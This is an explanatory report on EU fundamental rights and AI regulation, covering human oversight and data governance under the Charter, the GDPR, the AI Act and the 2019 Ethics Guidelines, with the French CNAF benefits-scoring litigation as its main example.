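# Human oversight, privacy and fundamental rights in EU AI regulation

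## Which rights and which EU rules are involved?

European Union law places two requirements on the automated systems that public authorities and companies use to decide about people. Human oversight means that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is running. Privacy and data governance concerns how an organisation chooses, collects, checks and protects the data the system relies on. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, derived both requirements from fundamental rights in its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the 2019 Guidelines). Both are now legally binding, chiefly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

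### A benefits agency that scores its recipients

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, runs an algorithm that gives benefit recipients a risk score, and it uses the scores to choose whom to check. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by one of the groups suing the agency, the algorithm produces more than 13 million scores a month from data on more than 32 million people. Having a low income, being unemployed, or receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits raises the score. The agency also uses data about recipients' spouses and children, according to the English text of the legal claim published by Amnesty International (2024), and 13.5 million of the people its benefits reach are children.

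Fifteen organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined them in January 2026. They argue that the scoring breaches data protection law and discriminates against the poorest recipients. As a fallback, they argue that it has no legal basis. The French ombudsperson sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirms the discrimination. In January 2026 the agency published the source code of its current algorithm, which it had earlier refused to release. The claimants want the court to ban the system outright.

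### The rights at stake

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter; European Union, 2016) is the EU's bill of rights and has the same legal force as its treaties. Six of its articles matter most for automated decisions.

Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes human dignity "inviolable". Lawyers cite it to argue that automated systems should not treat a person as a mere object of processing, for example by assigning a score without requiring an official to examine the basis for it.

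Articles 7 and 8 sound alike and often apply together, but they cover different wrongs. Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. It limits how far the agency may look into someone's life, for instance by working out from scattered records whom a single mother lives with. Article 8 protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, even if mundane, and sets conditions for handling it. Whoever processes the data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or some other legitimate basis in law. The person has a right to see the data and to have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. An agency can therefore breach Article 8 without intruding on someone's private life, for instance by refusing to correct a wrong income figure.

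Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, ethnic or social origin, property, disability or age. A score that goes up when someone receives disability benefits plainly raises the issue of disability discrimination. Unemployment and low income are harder cases because the list doesn't name them, although it does include property and social origin, and the words "such as" leave it open to other grounds.

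Article 41, on good administration, gives people a right to impartial and fair treatment within a reasonable time. An authority must hear a person before it takes an individual measure against them, let them see their file, and give reasons for its decision. Article 41 applies only to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, but national authorities have corresponding duties under a general principle of EU law when they apply EU law. In the French case, a recipient in Lyon would therefore rely on that principle rather than on Article 41.

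Article 47 guarantees everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated an effective remedy before a tribunal and a fair and public hearing. It also guarantees legal aid to people who cannot afford a lawyer, where they need it for access to justice. This remedy is of little use to a person who does not know that a score exists.

Under Article 51, the Charter binds the EU's institutions in all their work but binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The scope of that phrase has long been disputed. The Court of Justice judge Koen Lenaerts, in *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2012), read it broadly enough to include cases in which a state derogates from EU law. The benefits agency is a fairly simple case. France may decide by national law who gets a family allowance, but an agency that processes personal data to police the allowance is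 applying the GDPR, which is EU law, so the Charter covers at least that processing.

### When may an authority limit a right?

Few of these rights are absolute. The state may look into bank records to catch fraud, and it may keep files on people who would prefer that it did not. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions, in wording that its drafters took from earlier judgments of the Court of Justice, as the official explanation reproduced in FRA's *Scope and interpretation of rights and principles* records (FRA is the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights). A court works through them roughly in this order:

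1. A law must provide for the limitation. An agency cannot begin scoring millions of households on the strength of an internal memo, which is why the French claimants plead the missing legal basis as a separate point.
2. The limitation must respect the essence of the right. Some core has to survive, whatever the purpose. A rule that barred people from ever seeing or correcting their data would be in trouble here, before anyone asked how much fraud it prevented.
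3. The aim must be one of general interest that the EU recognises, or the protection of other people's rights. Protecting public money from fraud passes easily.
4. The measure must be necessary and must genuinely serve that aim. If a less intrusive method would work about as well, the authority has to use it.
5. The measure must be proportionate, so that the harm to the people affected does not outweigh the gain.

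A scoring system is most open to challenge at steps four and five, and the French agency's own advisers seem to recognise this. CNAF (2025) recorded in its notes of an ethics discussion about its targeting model that the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU states belong, has urged authorities since 2017 to abandon such models and choose people for checks at random, or at the very least to justify the targeting rigorously. According to the notes, a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. For the purposes of Article 52(1), random selection is the less intrusive alternative, and the agency would have to explain why it is not enough. The notes also describe the room for human intervention as a central question.

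Dignity stands apart. Because it is inviolable, an authority cannot use the five steps to excuse a violation of it.

EU lawmakers have to pass the same test. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and, among other things, banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the lawmakers argue that the ban protects the rights of others, including dignity and private life, and that they drew it narrowly. For intimate images, it covers only realistic depictions made without consent. Companies whose systems have other purposes need only take "reasonable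 and adequate" precautions. The lawmakers conclude that the ban leaves the essence of both freedoms intact and that the interference is proportionate, though a court could disagree.

### Which rules bind whom?

Below the Charter sit more detailed rules, and beside it stands an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter | Binding, with the rank of a treaty | EU bodies; member states when they implement EU law |
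| European Convention on Human Rights | Binding treaty | The states that joined it, including every EU member, whether or not EU law is involved |
| GDPR | Binding and directly applicable | Companies and public bodies that process personal data |
| Police data directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680) | Binding through national laws that carry it out | Police, prosecutors and other authorities that process data to deal with crime |
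| 2019 Guidelines | Voluntary | Nobody |
| AI Act | Binding and directly applicable, in stages | Those who supply AI systems and those who use them professionally, public or private |

The Charter and the Convention deliberately overlap. Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope, though EU law may provide more protection. The article numbers are easy to confuse because the right to private life is Article 7 in the Charter but Article 8 in the Convention. The Charter's Article 8 covers personal data, which has no separate article in the Convention. For a claimant, the Convention's main advantage is that it applies even where a state acts under purely national law.

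Which data protection law applies depends on who is processing the data and why. A benefits agency that checks claims does so under the GDPR. If it refers a suspected fraud to the police, they process the data for their investigation under the Law Enforcement Directive.

The AI Act adds to these laws and replaces none of them. Under its Article 2(7), as the AI Omnibus rewrote it, EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data, with two carve-outs: one for finding and correcting bias, the other for supervised test environments. An agency could meet every duty in the AI Act and still break the GDPR. (A separate proposal of November 2025, the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. It has not become law.)

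### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the Act's strictest duties. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems carry minimal or no risk and are largely unregulated by the Act. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, with duties that depend on what the model can do.

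An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is based on product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is based on Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it under set conditions.

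Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a case close to the French one, in which a system flags applications for sickness benefits as possibly fraudulent and passes them to a caseworker. The Commission regards this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Being designed to catch fraud does not exempt the system either, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud in its item on credit scoring but not in its item on benefits.

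Under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter, a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that summarises medical reports would qualify if a caseworker must then review the relevant information in them. But the filter does not apply to any system that performs profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Giving an individual recipient a fraud score is profiling. If the Commission keeps its draft reading, and if the scoring software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, the French agency would struggle to argue that its software is not high-risk.

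The Act then divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider builds a system or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional capacity. A city that buys a fraud detector from a software company is a deployer, while an agency that builds one and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision on human oversight, divides oversight measures between the two roles. The provider builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider would build in an override function, and the deployer would assign a caseworker to use it.

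### What applies now, and what comes later

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

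The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

The schedule below uses the new dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the AI Omnibus.

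| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
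| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for public authorities' older high-risk systems to comply |

In December 2026, an agency that scores benefit recipients must comply in full with the GDPR, and with the Charter where it applies. The Convention binds the state the agency belongs to. Under the AI Act, the agency is subject to the bans, the literacy duty and any relevant transparency rules. The AI Omnibus softened the literacy duty, so no one has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The ban on social scoring could be relevant, since the Commission's draft guidelines treat a benefits score as high-risk only if it is not already prohibited.

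The Act's high-risk duties, which include human oversight and data governance, do not yet apply to the agency. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. If an agency introduces a scoring tool before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the tool's provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

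## How did the 2019 guidelines connect oversight and privacy to fundamental rights?

In June 2018, before proposing any law on AI, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines on what makes an AI system trustworthy. Its 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, and consumer and civil rights organisations. The group published a draft in December 2018, which drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text, the 2019 Guidelines, came out on 8 April 2019.

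The experts built their text on fundamental rights partly because they agreed on little else. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that human rights gave people of very different backgrounds common ground, and that a framework based on them stood a better chance of acceptance outside Europe. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) also contains a more commercial reason: Europeans have applied these rights for decades, so investors and innovators would know roughly what to expect.

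### From rights to requirements

The Guidelines start with five families of rights drawn from the EU treaties, the Charter and international human rights law: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights. From these the experts derived four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system works and why it produced a given result).

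The guidelines derive seven requirements from these principles. Two are human agency and oversight, and privacy and data governance. Under the other five, AI systems should be technically robust and safe, transparent, fair to the whole range of people they affect, and beneficial to society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for what they do.

The guidelines end with a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The High-Level Expert Group on AI tested the list with volunteers until December 2019 and published the revised version as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

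The December draft shows how informed consent can be derived from a fundamental right. It starts with the right to dignity, which means that every human being has inherent value, whatever their job or appearance. Because people have this value, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Autonomy calls for informed consent because nobody can choose without information.

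The final text connects human oversight to fundamental rights in much the same way. It links autonomy to dignity and liberty (Articles 1 and 6 of the Charter) and treats human oversight as part of what autonomy requires. For example, a person loses some control over her life to a machine when her benefits depend on an output that no official can question.

The guidelines connected privacy to fundamental rights less directly. They derived it from the prevention of harm, which they tied to the right to physical and mental integrity in Article 3 of the Charter, although Articles 7 and 8 already protect private life and personal data. This matters because data protection law does not depend on harm. An agency that keeps old bank statements for years longer than it needs them may hurt nobody and still breach Article 8.

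So the derivation is an argument about priorities and falls well short of a proof. The experts conceded in the draft that the path from rights to values only "appears to be linear", and that values often come before rights. Between December and April they reduced the five principles to four and the ten requirements to seven, while the underlying rights stayed the same. They dropped "do good", a principle taken from a project that had adapted medical ethics to AI. They also merged four requirements into two, combining human oversight with respect for autonomy, and data governance with privacy. The second merger put two rather different concerns under one heading, since a completely accurate dataset can still intrude on the privacy of the people in it.

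### Human agency and oversight

Where an AI system could harm fundamental rights, the Guidelines call for an impact assessment before development. Developers should consider whether they can reduce the risks, and whether the remaining risks are justified as necessary in a democratic society to respect other people's rights and freedoms. That wording echoes the European Convention on Human Rights, and the assessment resembles the necessity and proportionality steps of Article 52(1) of the Charter. For the French benefits agency, it would have meant comparing risk scores with random checks before anyone wrote the code. The AI Act later made an assessment compulsory for certain deployers, but at a later point, before first use. The Guidelines also call for a way for outsiders to report systems that might infringe rights.

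The rights assessment also comes first in the 2020 list. Its sample questions cover discrimination, the rights of the child, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces several of them. None of the sample questions covers the rights to good administration and an effective remedy, which a person in dispute with a benefits office is most likely to need.

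Human agency means that people can make their own informed decisions about an AI system. They should have the knowledge and tools to understand it reasonably well and, where possible, to challenge it, and it should not manipulate them in ways they cannot detect. The experts considered the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects key to human agency. This right was already law under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Guidelines attach it to "users", which fits public administration poorly because the caseworker uses the system but the decision affects the recipient. The group corrected this in ALTAI by referring to "end-users" and "subjects". An organisation must consider whether either group could be confused about whether a decision came from an algorithm, and whether it makes them adequately aware when one did. It must also consider whether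 end-users might rely too much on the system, and what it has done to prevent that.

Human oversight comes in three forms, and the Guidelines define each by what a person is able to do.

**Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. If software flags an application for sickness benefit as suspicious, for example, a caseworker opens the file, reads the medical evidence and decides before any payment stops. The experts warned that this form of oversight is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Reviewing each of the French agency's 13 million monthly scores for one minute would take over 1,400 full-time staff. The agency could, however, have a person step in later, when a score is about to lead to an inspection or a suspended payment.

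**Human-on-the-loop** means people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. A tax office might let software issue routine assessments without anyone reading them. Its staff would set the thresholds beforehand, then check the results each week and stop the software if, say, rejections in one district doubled.

**Human-in-command** means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use the system. For example, a city council could decide not to score disability claimants, or it could allow scoring but let caseworkers disregard the score. Under the Guidelines, human-in-command can also include ensuring that people can override the system's decisions.

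These forms of oversight catch different mistakes. A caseworker with one file in front of her may notice that the income figure is wrong, but she cannot tell whether the software flags disabled people twice as often as others. The monitoring team can see that pattern but will probably never hear about the income figure. Neither has the authority to decide that the agency should go back to random checks. An agency that points to a "human in the loop" has met only part of the requirement. The experts added that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, and that public enforcers must also be able to exercise oversight.

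To answer the questions on oversight in the 2020 list, an organisation selects the forms of oversight that apply and states whether the people responsible have had specific training. It also records whether it can detect and respond to adverse effects, and whether there is a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide from a research network, counts 19 questions on agency and oversight together. Many are yes-or-no questions. An organisation could truthfully answer yes to the one on training after a half-hour slide show, and no outside body checks the answers.

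### Privacy and data governance

The Guidelines say that privacy must be protected throughout an AI system's life cycle. This protection covers the information people provide at the start and the information the system later generates about them. A risk score is of the second kind, since the person it describes did not supply it. The Guidelines also warn that records of ordinary behaviour can reveal a person's sexual orientation, religion or political views. They call for a guarantee that organisations will not use the data to discriminate unlawfully or unfairly against the people it describes.

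The matching questions in ALTAI draw heavily on the GDPR. The organisation considers how the system affects privacy, data protection and physical, mental and moral integrity, and whether people can flag privacy problems. It states whether it used personal data to develop or train the system. It then goes through a list of measures, some already compulsory, such as carrying out a data protection impact assessment, involving a data protection officer early in the project, and collecting no more data than necessary. One question covers non-personal data, which can also have privacy implications.

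Quality and integrity concern whether data is reliable. Data may contain errors and socially constructed biases, which the Guidelines call on organisations to address before training. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data. This matters because malicious data can change how a system behaves, especially if the system keeps learning. The Guidelines also call on organisations to test and document their datasets at every stage, including for systems they bought from others.

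The experts seem to have changed their minds about errors in data. Their December draft suggested that mistakes in large datasets "will be diluted" because correct actions usually outnumber them, but the final text drops this suggestion. The reasoning holds for random mistakes, but if fraud inspectors, for example, have spent years checking mostly single mothers, a bigger dataset contains more of the same skew.

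In the guidelines, "access to data" refers to access within the organisation, not to a person's right to see her own file, which Article 8 of the Charter and the GDPR guarantee. A protocol should set out who may see personal data and in what circumstances, and only qualified staff who need the data should get it. In the 2020 list, this becomes a question about limiting access to qualified staff and logging each time someone opens or changes the data.

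The Guidelines link their principles to Charter articles but do not link the individual elements of each requirement to them, so the table matches each element to the rights that would be less protected without it. The GDPR provisions in the last column already applied in 2019, while the AI Act provisions came five years later.

| Element | Charter rights it serves | Reason | Binding provision |
|---|---|---|---|
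| Rights assessment before development | Potentially all; most often private life (7), data protection (8), non-discrimination (21) | Developers can still redesign or abandon the system | AI Act, Article 27; GDPR, Article 35 |
| Informed choice and no solely automated decisions | Dignity (1), data protection (8), good administration (41), effective remedy (47) | People cannot contest a decision if they do not know how it came about | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 |
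| Human oversight | Dignity (1), non-discrimination (21), good administration (41), effective remedy (47) | Someone must be able to notice an error or a skewed pattern and stop it | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Privacy across the life cycle | Private life (7), data protection (8) | The system keeps producing new information about people | GDPR, Articles 5 and 25 |
| Quality and integrity of data | Data protection (8), non-discrimination (21) | Wrong or skewed records lead to wrong or skewed decisions | GDPR, Article 5(1)(d); AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 |
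| Access to data | Private life (7), data protection (8) | Each additional person who can open a file could misuse it | GDPR, Articles 5(1)(f) and 32 |

### Red lines and the charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who helped write the Guidelines, was their most vocal critic. He said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were asked to define "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that, after several workshops, the pair proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of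 the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account and particularly blamed the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

By Klöver and Fanta's count, half of the group's 52 members represented industry, with 23 from companies and three from lobby associations. Only four were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations for consumer protection and civil rights. Pachl pointed out that the group had no academic specialist in data protection, a strange omission for a body writing a requirement on privacy.

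Public documents support only part of this story. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's December draft, the section on these uses was already headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", and a note said the members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were. At least in that section, then, the softer label was in place before the public consultation began. But the final text dropped a flat prohibition that had been in the draft: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The Guidelines allow scoring if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair, so a benefits agency could score people if it met those conditions. The draft was not consistent either, since a few pages after the prohibition, the experts accepted scoring in a limited domain as long as the procedure was fully transparent and, ideally, people could opt out.

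Industry pressure does not explain every deletion. Smuha recalls that the group was most divided over the long-term risks of AI that might match human intelligence or make its own moral judgements. Members debated these risks until the last hour of their last meeting, and she writes that the camps often did not match the stakeholder groups. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her account. They report that the members who threatened to withdraw if the passage on these risks stayed were an ethicist, Virginia Dignum, and a philosopher, Luciano Floridi, and that the passage was reduced to a footnote.

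The Guidelines kept something like a red line. They provide that some rights, such as dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". In *AI at the service of society*, slides for a talk at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) noted this point directly below his complaint that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The rule is weak because it names no forbidden practice and lets the organisation that wants the system decide for itself whether it has reached the limit.

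Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies cultivate a debate about ethics to delay or prevent binding law. He thought politicians sometimes did the same. Yet in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article published that week, he also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, though he was "not proud" of the compromise. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. Haggstrom had worked with him on passages that the final version left out.

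Smuha answered the charge by arguing that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so it was unfair to blame the experts for delivering them. After commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. As a result, the Guidelines list "lawful" and "ethical" as separate conditions of trustworthy AI and state that they are no substitute for current or future regulation. All members signed, although each had the right to publish a dissent. Smuha's best evidence is that the group then advised the EU, in June 2019, to consider making traceability, auditability and advance oversight compulsory for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Smuha was the group's coordinator, so she knew the drafting process well but also had a stake in defending it.

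Some participants wanted both ethics guidelines and law. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, urged the Commission to test and improve the Guidelines and to set its own red lines. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out options for regulating AI, disappointed many in the group. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

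The EU did pass the AI Act, which counts against the stronger version of Metzinger's charge, that ethics would replace law. It is harder to say whether the ethics debate delayed the Act, since nobody knows how fast the Commission would have moved without that debate. The Act only partly follows his red lines. It bans social scoring and, with listed exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It requires disclosure of AI that could be mistaken for a human, and it does not cover military systems.

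### What recital 27 does with the Guidelines

Lawmakers recalled the Guidelines in recital 27 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, but did not copy them into its articles. The recital lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". In the recital, human agency and oversight means that AI serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and works in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. Privacy and data governance means following privacy and data protection rules and using data of high quality and integrity. Neither the recital nor Article 14, which makes oversight binding for high-risk systems, includes the three forms of oversight.

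Under the recital, developers should build the Guidelines' principles into AI models when possible, and the principles should serve as a basis for the voluntary codes of conduct that the Act encourages. Standards bodies, companies and others may also draw on them for best practices. None of this affects the Act's binding requirements or other EU law.

A benefit recipient therefore cannot win a case by showing that an agency ignored the Guidelines or never filled in ALTAI. She needs a binding provision, such as one of those in the last column of the table. If the wording of that provision is unclear, recital 27 may still help her, because the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles of a law, though not to override them. Her lawyer could cite the recital to argue that oversight under Article 14 has to protect the dignity and autonomy of the person being scored, as well as the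 accuracy of the score.

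## What does the AI Act mean by human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight is for and what the people who carry it out must be able to do, but it does not define the term. The article binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 26 adds duties for deployers. For systems used in public benefits, both articles start to apply on 2 December 2027.

### What must the provider build?

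Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems with an interface and other features that let people oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Even if all its scores are correct, a fraud detector breaks this rule as soon as the company sells it if nobody can question those scores or switch it off.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider should foresee that caseworkers may misuse the tool by treating a flag as proof of fraud. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality. A company that trained its model on skewed records would therefore struggle to justify relying on caseworkers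 to catch the resulting errors.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act's stated aim for human oversight does not include autonomy, the principle from which the 2019 Guidelines derived oversight. A person who objects to a machine judging her at all, rather than to a particular error, would have to present her objection as a matter of fundamental rights, most likely dignity.

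Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which gives the lawmakers' explanation, adds that where appropriate the system should have built-in limits that it cannot itself override. For example, fraud software might be able to add a file to a caseworker's queue but be technically unable to suspend a payment.

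Paragraph 4 is more concrete and lists five abilities that the provider must give to overseers. A hypothetical case shows what they could mean in practice. A caseworker opens the file of a woman on sickness benefit, and the software has given her a fraud score of 82.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the caseworker's screen might show |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | A note that the score predicts overpayments, which are often innocent mistakes; an alert when flags in her district suddenly double |
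| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output | The score stays hidden until she has recorded her own view of the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | The factors that raised the score, and a warning that 82 is a ranking and does not mean an 82% chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "no check needed" button that takes no more clicks than "open a check"; a way to restore a suspended payment |
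| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A button that stops all new flags while benefits continue to be paid |

The phrase "safe state" in the last row suits machinery, since a robot arm usually stops being dangerous when it stops moving. It is harder to apply to a benefits system, because stopping one while 3,000 payments are on hold leaves people waiting for their rent money. Article 14 doesn't say which default the provider should choose when a system is stopped.

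The five abilities also go to whoever the deployer assigns to oversight, and that need not be the caseworker. An agency could let the caseworker override a score but let only a head of department use the stop button.

Article 14 mentions automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the drafting history to explain why it names only this one. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the mention as a duty to notify, which a line in the manual would satisfy. They think a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not enough, because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective.

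Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the opposite error. A provider could protect itself by designing a screen that constantly casts doubt on the output, and overseers would then reject good recommendations along with bad ones. They suggest that the lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. In a benefits office, such a mistake could mean that a caseworker wrongly rejects a recommendation to pay a claimant.

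Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people did not engage with the content of an explanation and took its presence as a general sign that the system was competent. The list of factors in the table could therefore make a caseworker more confident in a wrong score.

### What must the agency add?

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An agency that deploys a system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that even correct use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

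The AI Omnibus softened the general duty to promote AI literacy but did not change the requirement that agencies assign oversight to competent people. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, this competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy.

Suppose a company sells the agency a tool with everything in the table. The agency expects each caseworker to clear 90 flagged files a day, at about five minutes per file. Caseworkers need a manager's approval to override a flag but not to accept one. Has anyone broken the law?

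The company has probably complied, since it supplied a system that people could oversee. It would be at greater legal risk if its safeguards only worked when a caseworker had twenty minutes and it never mentioned this in the instructions. If the company did mention it, the agency is breaking its duty to follow the instructions.

The agency is in a weaker position. A caseworker who needs permission to disagree hardly has "authority". Lack of time is harder to challenge because Article 26 does not mention time, so a claimant would have to argue that enough time is part of "necessary support". The claimant could draw on Laux and Ruschemeier, who note that workload is a known cause of automation bias that the deployer controls and the provider does not. They therefore read the deployer's duties together with Article 14, though they call this reading plausible rather than certain.

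Article 26(3) preserves the agency's freedom to organise its own resources, but ties that freedom to carrying out the oversight measures that the provider indicated. It would be odd if an agency could use the freedom to defeat those measures. Corrêa and colleagues go further and argue that the freedom comes with an obligation to work out and test the overseers' tasks, because otherwise too much of the burden falls on the staff, whom they call "the last and weakest link".

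The failure would take some work to prove, because one bad decision rarely shows that a caseworker was deferring to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much, and they expect courts to rely instead on experts who review the working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. If the agency controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log in which one caseworker closes 90 files a day and overrides two flags in a month would suggest deference, although a very accurate tool could produce the same log.

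Part of the problem is that the provider chooses most of the oversight measures before the tool arrives, yet may know little about the office that will use them. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not oblige providers and deployers to cooperate on oversight beforehand. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers that way, but by then the agency is already scoring people. The provider may also lack information about the model underlying its own tool. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. They warn that if the model's maker withholds technical details, the software's provider may struggle to show that it complies, and the deployer may struggle to oversee the software.

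### When do two people have to check?

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying a person at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a face scan that only confirms the identity of someone logging in to a benefits account.

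Recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but it keeps the burden light. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, so a security guard and a colleague at the next desk could do the checks. Automatic log entries may be a sufficient record. The requirement to verify the match separately should prevent one person from simply endorsing the other's decision. Even so, two people who look at the same blurred image and the same high match score may well make the same mistake.

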